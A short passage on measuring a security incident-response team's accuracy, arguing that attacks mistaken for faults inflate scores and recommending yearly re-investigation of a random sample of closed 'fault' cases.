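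The scores will overstate the team's accuracy if nobody reopens closed cases, because attacks that responders mistook for faults will count as correct answers. Having someone else reinvestigate a random sample of the "faults" each year would catch some of these attacks and give the next responder a better base rate.
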